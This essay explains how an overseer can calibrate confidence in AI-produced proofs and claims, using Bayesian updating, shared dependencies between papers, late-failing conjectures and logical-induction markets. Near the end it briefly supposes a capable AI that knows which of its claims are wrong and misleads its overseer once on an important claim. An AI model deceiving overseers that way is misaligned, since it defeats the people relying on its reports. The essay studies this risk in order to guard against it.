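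An overseer shouldn't use the model's output as a probability that a proof is sound. Viteri and DeDeo say that it describes how people come to believe proofs, and that a theorem with an error in its logic could win belief in the same explosive way. The model's links only push neighboring claims toward agreement, so the favorable result depends on the reader starting out inclined to believe the claims. When the starting belief was close to 0.5, parts of some networks settled on false for every claim. The *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics, also reached 0.906, not far below the 0.932 of the Coq proof about the algorithm for greatest common divisors.

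The study also included no invalid mathematical proofs, so it did not test whether errors affect the network. Until someone compares valid and invalid proofs, an overseer has no value of d for the feeling that everything in a proof fits together. If invalid proofs produce that feeling as often as valid ones, d is zero and the feeling should not change the overseer's confidence.

Scott Aaronson, whom Viteri and DeDeo quote, gives a better account of why mathematicians feel certain. He says they describe "the scenery from a new vantage point" that the steps helped them reach, rather than multiplying the chances of an oversight at each step. Someone who understands a proof in this way can often replace a broken step with another. This understanding gives them a real reason to be confident in the claim, but an overseer can benefit from it only by asking such a person and knowing how often people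 like them have been right.

### Independent lines of proof

Two separate arguments for a claim justify more confidence than one. Wolpert and Kinney say their model provides a Bayesian justification for this long-standing intuition. They represent the community of mathematicians as a partly random computer that repeats three steps forever: it adds open questions to a list, tries to answer them, and moves any answered question to a list of accepted claims. Because of the randomness, the computer could have produced many different bodies of mathematics, each with its own probability. The probability of an answer to one question can then depend on which other claims the computer has accepted.

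Suppose an apparently good argument turns up four times as often for true claims as for false ones. By Bayes' rule, a claim with a starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.8 after one such argument and to 0.94 after a second, if the second is independent of the first. If the second only restates the first, the probability stays at 0.8.

Even arguments with no step in common aren't fully independent, because a false claim guarantees an error in every argument for it. The calculation with two 20-step arguments gave a 0.967 chance that at least one is sound, which is too high if the overseer gives the claim itself only a 0.9 chance of being true. If each argument still has a 0.818 chance of being sound, but they fail independently only when the claim is true, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.89. Adding more arguments of the same kind can't raise that chance above 0.9. To exceed 0.9,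 the overseer has to update the probability of the claim itself, by checking the arguments or finding other evidence.

The main threat to independence between AI-written proofs is a common source. Two proofs from the same model may rest on the same misremembered lemma, and two models may have learned it from the same paper. The overseer should compare the proofs' cited results and central constructions. If two proofs share one of these, they should count as a single line of evidence up to the shared result or construction.

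It can take time to learn how two proofs are related. Quanta Magazine reports that after Levent Alpöge produced a proof that a certain mathematical object exists, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said the formal proof was making people confident that the statement is correct, but the work of digesting Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had "just begun". An overseer could raise the probability of the statement at once, but any increase in confidence in the details of Alpöge's argument would depend on the results of that work.

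### One wrong sign and three papers

In the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October, by contrast, several results depended on the same piece of reasoning. Retraction Watch reported that one sign error led to the withdrawal of all three, two of them because they relied on a construction affected by the error. A reader could have checked every new inference in those two papers without finding anything wrong.

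Suppose three papers rely on the same construction, which has a 0.9 chance of being right, and each paper's remaining steps have a 0.95 chance. Each paper is then sound with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If the papers were independent, all three would fail only 0.3 percent of the time. Because they share the construction, all three fail about 10 percent of the time. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared construction an overseer should expect the failures to cluster.

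This changes the updates as well:

- If a perfect check clears all the steps that belong only to one paper, that paper rises from 0.855 to 0.9 and can go no higher until someone checks the construction.
- If the construction passes a perfect check, all three papers rise to 0.95 at once.
- If the overseer hears only that one of the papers has failed, the chance that a second has failed too jumps from 0.145 to 0.71.

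In the last case, it is most useful to find out where the error was. If it was in steps that only the failed paper uses, the other two are as likely to be correct as before, or slightly more. If it was in the construction, both fail as they stand. OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper, according to 金融界, so readers could work out what else the flaw affected.

An overseer needs a record of these dependencies before anything goes wrong. In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, Pelc (2014) imagines such a record in a thought experiment where journals require a formal derivation of every theorem and each theorem that passes gets an identification number. Later authors would have to quote that number when they used the result, and a central archive would store the links. An overseer who learned that a theorem was faulty could then use the archive to list everything built on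 it. For ordinary manuscripts, someone has to compile this list by reading the citations, and the list may miss a construction that a paper borrows without stating it as a theorem.

The two dependent papers may still be useful. If their own steps are right, their conclusions follow from any construction with the required properties, so finding another one would establish both results without a new proof.

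### What a withdrawn proof leaves behind

The probabilities so far are that the argument is sound. The probability that the claim is true is, as before, P(true) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × t, where t is the chance that the claim is true if the argument is unsound.

If t is 0.5 for the 40-step proof with equal risks, the claim's probability before any checking is 0.669 + 0.331 × 0.5, or 0.83. It rises to 0.91 after 20 steps pass a perfect check. If a checker then finds a fatal error in the other 20 steps, P(sound) becomes zero and the claim's probability falls to 0.5. It stays above zero because the error removes one reason to believe the claim without giving any direct reason to think it false.

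It may still end up lower than it was before the proof appeared. Let q be the probability of the claim before anyone offered a proof, and let s be the chance that a proof offered for a true claim is sound. If the system would have offered a proof whether or not the claim was true, then

t = q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

With q = 0.8 and s = 0.75, this is 0.5. The failure to prove the claim counts against it because the system usually proves true claims of this kind. With s = 0.1, as on a very hard problem where even true claims seldom get a sound proof, the result is 0.78. The failure is then almost no evidence against the claim, and the overseer's confidence returns nearly to where it was.

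The sign error may belong to the second kind. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry. Someone who believed the conjecture in September had little reason to abandon it in October just because one attempt at a special case had failed.

How much an error should lower confidence in a claim also depends on whether the error can be repaired. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't be repaired. A newly reported error may be easy to repair, so it should lower the probability of the claim less than a withdrawal does. In October, though, the withdrawals came within a day of publication, which left little time to attempt repairs. A failed repair is stronger evidence against an argument when competent people have spent a long time trying to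 fix it.

The same reasoning applies to formal proofs. Pelc writes that when a proof checker rejects a derivation, the rejection amounts to "you missed this time, try again". The theorem may be true, and even the informal proof may be right, since the mistake could have been made in translating it. Pelc doubted that anyone could carry out full derivations for many theorems. The large Lean proofs of 2026 have considerably weakened that objection, but his account of what a rejection would mean doesn't depend on it.

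Some unsound arguments do have false conclusions. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think an influential 1996 paper was wrong to claim that the object in Alpöge's proof could not exist. Finding an error in the 1996 argument earlier would only have reopened the question, because showing that the claim was false required a proof that the object exists.

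## Updating when some cases of a general claim pass

An overseer who can't follow an argument may still be able to test its conclusion. If an AI system claims that something is true of every whole number, a computer can try the first million. A single failure refutes the claim. If nothing fails, the clean-check formula applies, this time to the claim instead of the argument. Here p is the starting probability that the claim is true, and d is the chance that the cases tried would have included a counterexample if the claim were false.

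### Belief while a search is running

The theorem prover that Horvitz and Klein studied stops as soon as it finds a counterexample, so a search that is still running counts as a clean check so far. It is harder to find d, the chance that the search would already have found a counterexample if the conclusion were false. Suppose a false conclusion has k counterexamples scattered at random, and the search has covered a share s of the space. The chance that any one counterexample is in the unsearched part is 1 − s, so d is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With 40 percent of the space searched, d is 0.40 if there is one counterexample and 0.78 if there are three.

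Horvitz and Klein measured d instead of assuming a value for k. They ran the prover on 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three terms. The conclusion followed in 30 percent of them, so p was 0.3. In 80 percent of the others, the prover found a counterexample by the time it had covered 40 percent of the space. If a search covers that much without finding one, the probability that the conclusion follows therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.68.

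They then repeated the experiment after sorting the terms within each clause by a rule of thumb. Sorting doesn't add or remove counterexamples, but here the prover tended to reach them earlier. After the prover had again covered 40 percent of the space, d was now 0.92, and a clean search raised the probability to 0.84.

These values of d hold only for random problems of this kind, each of which had a finite number of paths to search. Horvitz and Klein warn that in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of some kind, the search space can keep growing during the search, so it is hard to tell what share of it the prover has covered. For claims about all whole numbers, any finite number of checked cases is a zero share of the total, so d has to come from a judgment about where the first counterexample would lie.

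### Where the first counterexample would lie

The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. Gauss noticed that it always seemed to give slightly too many. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (Revers, 2025) recounts that Gauss checked this up to 3 million and that computers have now confirmed it up to 10¹⁹. But in 1914 Littlewood proved that the count of primes overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The earliest known place where this happens is near 1.39 × 10³¹⁶. Nobody knows whether it is the first, and a search by Bays and Hudson found possible earlier places from about 10¹⁷⁶.

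An overseer who has never heard of Littlewood's proof might give Gauss's claim a probability of 0.5 and think that the first failure, if there is one, is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 316. A check up to 10¹⁹ that finds no failure covers about 6 percent of those lengths, so it raises the probability only to 0.515. If the overseer had instead thought that any first failure had a 90 percent chance of being below 10¹⁹, the same check would have raised the probability to 0.909.

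Sometimes a few cases are enough. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) imagines learning that the largest possible value of some simple property of a network with n points is n − 1 for every n up to 10. He might find that very convincing, because anything that made the true formula more complicated would almost certainly have shown up by then. Checking small cases also helps expose careless statements. For example, the *Annals* theorem with the missing assumption about ℓ fails at ℓ = 1, the first value anyone would try.

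Passing early cases tends to raise confidence more than passing later ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 false conjectures of some kind first fail below 1,000, four first fail between 1,000 and 10¹⁹, and six fail only beyond that. If a conjecture of this kind starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, passing the first thousand cases raises that probability to 0.909. Passing all the remaining cases up to 10¹⁹ raises it only to 0.943.

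### Laplace's rule of succession

Another approach, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, counts successes. After n passes in a row, it puts the chance that the next case passes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same adjustment as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a benchmark score. By this rule, after 10¹⁹ passes, the chance that Gauss's claim fails at the next number is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

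That is a reasonable thing to believe about the next number, but the claim covers all numbers. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next m cases all pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that another 10¹⁹ cases all pass is only 0.5. It falls toward zero as m, the number of further cases, grows, so the rule gives zero probability to any claim about infinitely many numbers, however many of them have passed. Even Fermat's last theorem, which has been proved, would get zero. An overseer who applies the rule to every case could therefore never believe such a claim. Looking only at the probability that the next case passes would make the overseer far too confident in the claim.

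The rule fails here because it treats the cases as random draws, each with the same unknown chance of passing. The numbers up to 10¹⁹ are the smallest ones, which may be unlike the rest. Neighboring cases also depend on each other. According to *Prime Number Races*, the logarithmic integral exceeds the count of primes by 99,877,774 at 10¹⁹. The count rises by at most one per whole number, so it can't catch up within the next 99 million numbers. Testing them all would add 99 million successes to the record without providing any new evidence for the claim.

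Laplace's rule is suitable when an overseer can draw cases at random from the relevant range and only needs to know how often failures occur. If 1,000 random inputs all pass, the chance that the next random input fails is about 1 in 1,000. This is useful for a claim that a method nearly always works, but not for a theorem, which a single exception refutes.

### Conjectures that failed late

Several claims in number theory, including Gauss's, held for a great many cases but turned out to be false. One of them is Pólya's conjecture, which states that among the whole numbers from 1 to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors). Humphries (2011) reports in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* that the numerical evidence in 1919 went up to 1,500.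 Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Tanaka later found that the first failure is at 906,150,257. By the rule of succession, a pattern that had held up to 1,500 had about one chance in 600,000 of holding that far.

Franz Mertens studied a similar count that leaves out every number divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. He conjectured that the difference between the even and odd kinds up to x is always less than √x. In 1897 he published a 50-page table up to 10,000 and called the conjecture "very probable", according to Odlyzko and te Riele's *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*. Von Sterneck extended the table to 5 million and proposed a stricter limit of half √x for all x above 200, which he called "extremely probable". The stricter limit fails near 7.7 billion, where the difference is 43,947 and the limit is just over 43,946.

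Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens's own conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample. They used the first 2,000 zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, to show that the difference exceeds 1.06 times √x for some x. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated the difference for every x up to 10¹⁶. According to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), it never exceeds 0.571 times √x in that range, apart from a few values of x below 33. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the first counterexample is below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with roughly 8.5 billion billion digits.

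| Claim | Early check | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | Up to 1,500 | 906,150,257 |
| Von Sterneck's limit | Up to 5 million | About 7.7 billion |
| Mertens's conjecture | Up to 10,000 | Above 10¹⁶ and below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |
| li(x) always exceeds the count of primes | Up to 3 million | Above 10¹⁹ and no later than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

Experts already expected Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures to be disproved by the time they were. Albert Ingham had shown that each conjecture would imply exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeta function's zeros, and nobody could think of a reason for such relations to exist. Humphries writes that the disproof of Pólya's conjecture was "no major surprise". According to *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018), mathematicians began to doubt Mertens's conjecture in the 1940s, and by the late 1970s they were convinced that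 it would be disproved.

Meanwhile, Mertens's conjecture held in every case anyone tried. Ingham's result had lowered p, and more passing cases could do little to raise it, because any counterexamples were expected to be too large to check. Odlyzko and te Riele suspected that there were none below 10²⁰ or perhaps even 10³⁰. If they were right, a check up to 10¹⁶ that finds no counterexample has a d of almost zero.

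### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) describes how mathematicians judge conjectures before they have a proof. Corfield (2001) calls Pólya's approach an informal, qualitative type of Bayesianism. In one of Pólya's patterns of reasoning, a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true. A then becomes very much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable anyway.

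Gowers derives both versions from Bayes' rule. Since A implies B, B is certain if A is true, which gives the clean-check formula again, with 1 − d as the chance that B would be true even if A were false. If that chance is 0.99 and A starts at a probability of 0.5, confirming B raises the probability of A only to 0.503. With a chance of 0.02, it rises to 0.98.

Gowers applies this to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Learning that 10,000,000 is such a sum gives little evidence for the conjecture, because primes are so plentiful that an even number of this size is almost certain to be such a sum even if the conjecture fails somewhere else. A better test uses a model that treats the primes as random apart from a few obvious constraints. The model predicts roughly how many ways there are to write each even number as a sum of two primes, for example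 about twice as many for multiples of 3 as for other numbers of similar size. The real counts match these predictions very closely, which would be very unlikely if the model were badly wrong. If the model is right, Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true.

In another of Pólya's patterns, a conjecture becomes more credible when somebody proves an analogous one. Pólya tentatively suggests that both may follow from a more general statement. An overseer can use this pattern when people have already settled claims similar to the AI system's, but has to judge which similarities matter. If a closely analogous claim turns out to be false, the same reasoning lowers confidence in the AI's claim.

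### Whether checked cases support a conjecture at all

Philosophers disagree about how much this testing is worth. Gottlob Frege thought that numbers were poor ground for induction because they lack the uniformity that makes it reliable elsewhere. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Gowers reports that Alan Baker concluded such checking neither does nor should raise mathematicians' confidence much. One of Baker's reasons was that the numbers below any fixed limit are "minuscule", since almost all numbers are far larger.

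James Franklin and Alexander Paseau are more favorable to evidence short of proof. Franklin argues that it can give a conjecture some logical support, and Paseau that it can sometimes be enough for knowledge. Barak (2012) makes a similar case for computer science in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*. He thinks that refusing to weigh such evidence in that field would be too skeptical.

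Gowers replies that Baker's objection matters only if there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. This seems right, and it turns a general dispute about induction into a question about d. Baker's argument fits Gauss's claim very well, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the network with up to 10 points.

Gowers compares two patterns in decimal digits to show how one can tell. The number e^(π√163) has twelve nines in a row after its decimal point, so anyone who stopped there would take it for a whole number. The next digits are 25, and number theory explains the near miss. For π, the usual conjecture is that every sequence of digits turns up as often as it would by chance. If it is false, the bias would have to appear only after the 62.8 trillion digits calculated when Gowers wrote. He thinks almost any reason he can imagine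 for a bias would have made it obvious within the first million digits. So d was already high after a million digits, and the trillions since then have added little.

The margin by which cases pass can also be informative, but it should be compared with the size of the fluctuations that could erase it. Baker noted that larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being a sum of two primes, so a failure of Goldbach's conjecture looks less and less likely. Gauss's claim also seemed to become more likely, because the amount by which li(x) is too high grows from 1,700 at 10⁹ to almost 100 million at 10¹⁹. But the fluctuations also grow, at a rate close to √x/log x. As a multiple of √x/log x, the margin hardly changes, going from 1.1 at 10⁹ to 1.4 at 10¹⁹.

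Littlewood's theorem also helps explain why the failure comes so late. In his formula, the amount by which the count of primes sometimes exceeds the estimate includes the factor log log log x. This factor grows without limit, but it is only 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. An overseer who learns that such a slowly growing term could determine whether a claim holds should set d close to zero for any check that a computer could finish.

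### Expert belief and the results of 2026

AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026, so we can compare what experts believed with what turned out to be true. The best-documented beliefs concern the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Littlewood, Paul Turán and, for most of his life, Alan Turing thought it was false. By 2004 a computer had confirmed it for the first 10 trillion zeros. In 2023 Gowers gave it at least a 90 percent chance, "very much as a non-expert".

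Much of the disagreement was about where a counterexample would be. The number theorist Enrico Bombieri explained that one would probably lie near one of the function's rare, unusually high peaks. Andrew Odlyzko therefore looked much farther out, around 10²⁰, and found that 175 million consecutive zeros were all on the line. Gowers regards this as a more stringent test than the check of 10 trillion zeros, though it covered far fewer. It was especially good evidence against Turing's view, which *Watching Over the Zeroes* describes as the belief that counterexamples would become fairly common beyond some height. Odlyzko remained agnostic, because the function settles into its long-run behavior so slowly that even this region may not resemble regions much farther out.

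Mathematicians had also proved that at least 40 percent of the zeros are on the line. Gowers, who credits his colleague Aled Walker, argues that the zeros of such a natural function should either all be on the line or be scattered around it. If so, finding 40 percent exactly on the line would be very surprising unless the rest were there too. That would make the result much stronger evidence for the general claim than if the 40 percent were treated as a random sample, which would still allow many exceptions.

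The proof came in November 2026. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Gowers's forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01, which is better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored, because lower scores are better. One forecast is far too few to show whether he is well calibrated.

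Four other well-known claims turned out to be false that year:

- The unit distance conjecture limited how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- The Jacobian conjecture gave a condition under which a map made of polynomials can always be reversed.
- The polynomial Hirsch conjecture promised a short path along the edges between any two corners of a high-dimensional solid.
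- The 3SUM hypothesis stated that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in much less time than the square of the list's length.

Computer scientists had based many other results on the 3SUM hypothesis, but Abboud, Williams and Yu (2018) wrote in *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture* that there was "only circumstantial evidence" for it and for two similar hypotheses. Part of that evidence was that nobody had found a faster algorithm. Here d is the chance that somebody would have found one if it existed. The algorithm that refuted the hypothesis lowers the exponent only from 2 to 1.9992, an improvement so small that people could easily have missed it for decades.

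Gowers quotes a similar argument from Scott Aaronson about P and NP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different. Researchers have placed thousands of problems in P and shown that thousands of others are among the hardest in NP. If any problem were in both groups, the two classes would be equal, so the belief has had thousands of chances to fail. But a fast algorithm for any one of the hardest problems would yield fast algorithms for all of them, so these are thousands of approaches to one question, not independent tests. How strongly they support the belief depends on how likely those approaches were to find a fast algorithm if one exists.

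As Gowers notes, mathematicians don't usually attach precise numbers to their beliefs, so it is hard to score their views on these five claims. The five aren't a random sample, so the fact that only one was true doesn't show that experts were badly overconfident. A surprising result gets more attention than one that everybody expected, and false conjectures may be easier to settle than true ones. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was quick to check once found, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17 million lines of Lean.

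Suppose experts give each of 100 conjectures a 90 percent chance of being true, and exactly 90 are true. If AI systems disprove five of the ten false ones and prove five of the 90 true ones, half of the settled conjectures will be false, even though the experts were perfectly calibrated. A fair test of their calibration would use probabilities that experts wrote down in advance, and wait until most of the conjectures were settled.

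The older failures are a biased sample too. Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures are famous because they failed so late, and conjectures that fail early, say at 7, are seldom named. An overseer who estimated d from famous failures alone would set it too low for an untested claim. With AI systems, an overseer can collect a better record by logging every general claim a system proposes, including those that fail at once, and noting where each false one first failed.

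## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory gives every provable theorem a probability of 1, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A person who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Likewise, someone who has read only half of a correct proof, or none of it, should already be certain of the theorem. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

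Treating 0.8 as a frequency explains what the number means, but an overseer also needs to know which constraints the number should satisfy until someone finishes checking the proof.

### Earlier proposals

In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested applying the rules of probability only to the implications that a person knows about. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, treats "these premises imply this conclusion" as a separate statement whose probability rises to 1 when someone finds the proof. This helps explain how Einstein's theory of gravity could gain support from the discovery that it implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, so that a person has to respect only the logical connections within that set.

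All three proposals let an overseer give an unproved theorem a probability of 0.8, but they would also allow 0.1, because they put few limits on the probability before someone finds the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to the general approach of relaxing the rules.

Their own solution starts from the usual betting argument for the laws of probability. Suppose a person's probabilities are the prices at which they will buy or sell bets. If the prices break the laws, a bookmaker can combine bets so that the person loses whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can always win money from someone who doesn't, so only a logically omniscient person is safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that the prices be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power.

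### A market in sentences

The theory has three parts:

- A deductive process publishes a finite number of theorems each day. It could be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 each day for every sentence in a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
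- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. An efficient trader works out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labeling the sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such labelings, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

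Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day can be down by at most $4.50 before then. On day 10 the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10 under every remaining labeling. This $5 gain then grows by 50 cents a day forever, so the market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the process publishes a proof of "A or B", then ten shares in each, bought at 20 and 30 cents, cost $5 and are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would price provability instead of truth. Valuing shares under every remaining labeling avoids that problem and pushes the prices of a sentence and its negation toward a total of $1, even if neither has a proof.

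### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On each day n it works as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of b dollars and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy has left.
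3. It combines all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so trader 3 with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and its other members can lose only a limited amount. The $1 limit rules this out, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

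The search in the last step succeeds because a trader's orders must also change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

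### What the criterion guarantees

Pₙ(A) is the price of sentence A on day n. The first guarantee is that, for each sentence A, Pₙ(A) approaches a limit, P∞(A), as n grows. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limits obey the ordinary laws of probability. P∞(A) is 1 if A is provable and 0 if A is refutable. If A and B provably can't both be true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B). The prices therefore approach logical omniscience in the long run but don't have to meet that standard from the first day.

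A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to theorems before they are proved. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then Pₙ(Aₙ), the probability assigned to Aₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction and compare it to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without rigorous proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of these results, he could reasonably believe the next one before he could prove it.

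Few sources are right every time, so a result about frequencies is more useful to an overseer. Suppose again that a program can write down the sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on efficiently, and that each is either provable or refutable. Let Tᵢ be 1 if Aᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Traders can pick out some of the sentences by giving each a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which they can calculate efficiently and which may depend on past prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such set of weights with an infinite total,

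(w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

If every efficient way of picking out infinitely many of the sentences gives the same share of true ones, p, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p. For instance, if nobody can efficiently predict very distant digits of π, the probability assigned to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

### Pricing a stream of AI claims

Suppose an AI system makes one mathematical claim a day, 80 percent of its claims prove right, and no efficient trader can find a pattern that predicts which ones. If the market kept pricing new claims at 70 cents, a trader could buy a share in each and gain an average of 10 cents per claim. If it kept pricing them at 85 cents, a trader could sell a share in each and gain an average of 5 cents. Prices must approach 80 cents to rule out such profits.

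If there is a pattern in which claims are right, their prices diverge. Say two thirds of the claims are about combinatorics and 90 percent of those are right, while the other third are about geometry and 60 percent are right. The overall rate is still 80 percent. At a price of 80 cents, a trader gains an average of 10 cents on each combinatorics share bought and 20 cents on each geometry share sold. Traders can profit this way until the prices reach 90 cents for combinatorics and 60 cents for geometry.

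Above all, this reasoning requires someone to settle the claims eventually. The trader in the proof limits its risk by holding at most one share's worth of unsettled bets at a time. If each claim takes 30 days to settle, 1,000 one-share purchases take about 82 years, which the theory allows because it concerns the infinite long run. But if nobody ever settles the claims, the trader has to stop buying after one share, and nothing corrects the price.

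In practice, people settle only some claims. Suppose that half of the claims are easy to check and 95 percent of those are right, while only 65 percent of the hard half are. If people settle only the easy ones, the recorded success rate is 95 percent, and no trader can make money by betting that the hard claims are overpriced. An overseer who wants a reliable figure for the hard claims needs someone to settle a sample of them.

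The claims must also be different enough. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a group are true or false together, depending on whether one unpredictable digit is even. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but after a large group turns out true, the market's record looks very poor. They prove that the price approaches 50 cents anyway, using a weaker definition of pseudorandomness in which traders must mostly wait for one answer before betting on the next claim. AI claims that rely on the same doubtful lemma form a group of this kind.

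The theorem covers only sequences that a fixed program can write down efficiently, and real AI output may not be such a sequence. An AI system's accuracy can also change when its developer updates the model.

### How far an overseer can rely on the guarantees

None of these guarantees applies to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days doesn't violate the criterion. They also prove that no program can calculate in advance when the price of a theorem will come close to 1 and stay there. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible.

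The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run exactly but that has influenced practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, says the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

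Logical induction handles general claims better than Laplace's rule of succession, because its limiting price for a sentence is above zero unless the sentence is refutable. That price is also below 1 unless the sentence is provable, so a true but unprovable claim never becomes certain, however many cases pass. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can approach certainty in every true general claim and also have consistent limits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) still finds no computable probability function that tracks the logical structure of arithmetic in a natural way. Logical induction only partly meets that goal, because its daily prices are computable but become fully consistent only in the limit, which is not computable.

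A capable AI system may also detect patterns that the traders miss. It might be able to identify exactly which 20 percent of its claims are wrong while the market prices every claim at 80 cents. An overseer who relies on every claim will still be right 80 percent of the time, but one who relies only on the claims the AI recommends could do much better or much worse. If people settle the recommended claims and they keep turning out to be false, traders can learn to bet against the recommendations. But traders would have no such record to learn from if the AI misled the overseer only once, on a claim that mattered.

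### Using the traders' tests on real forecasts

An overseer can't run the algorithm but can check whether a simple betting strategy would have made money against a set of forecasts. In the invented calibration record, 48 of the 60 claims given 95 percent were correct. Suppose someone had sold a share in each of the 60 claims at 95 cents, with each share paying $1 if its claim was correct. They would have received $57 and paid out $48, for a profit of $9. The same calculation works for any group of claims picked out in advance by a simple rule, such as those in one field or those with proofs over 50 pages.

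Some rules will make a profit by luck. For 60 independent claims correctly priced at 80 cents, chance typically moves the result by about $3 in either direction. If the overseer tries 20 unrelated rules on sets of that size, about one of them will gain $5 or more by chance. The overseer should therefore test any rule that looks profitable again on later claims before changing any probabilities.

A second test looks for contradictions between forecasts and doesn't require anyone to settle the claims. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices come to respect logical relations between claims, provided that a program can list those relations efficiently. Suppose someone has checked that two lemmas together imply a theorem, but nobody has checked either lemma. Then the probabilities should satisfy

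P(theorem) ≥ P(lemma 1) + P(lemma 2) − 1

If the lemmas have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, the theorem should have a probability of at least 0.85. If the overseer gives it 0.60, a trader can buy a share in the theorem, sell one in each lemma and gain at least 25 cents whichever statements are true. At least one of the three probabilities must change, although the test doesn't show which. A half-checked proof is useful here because the checked part limits the probabilities for the rest.

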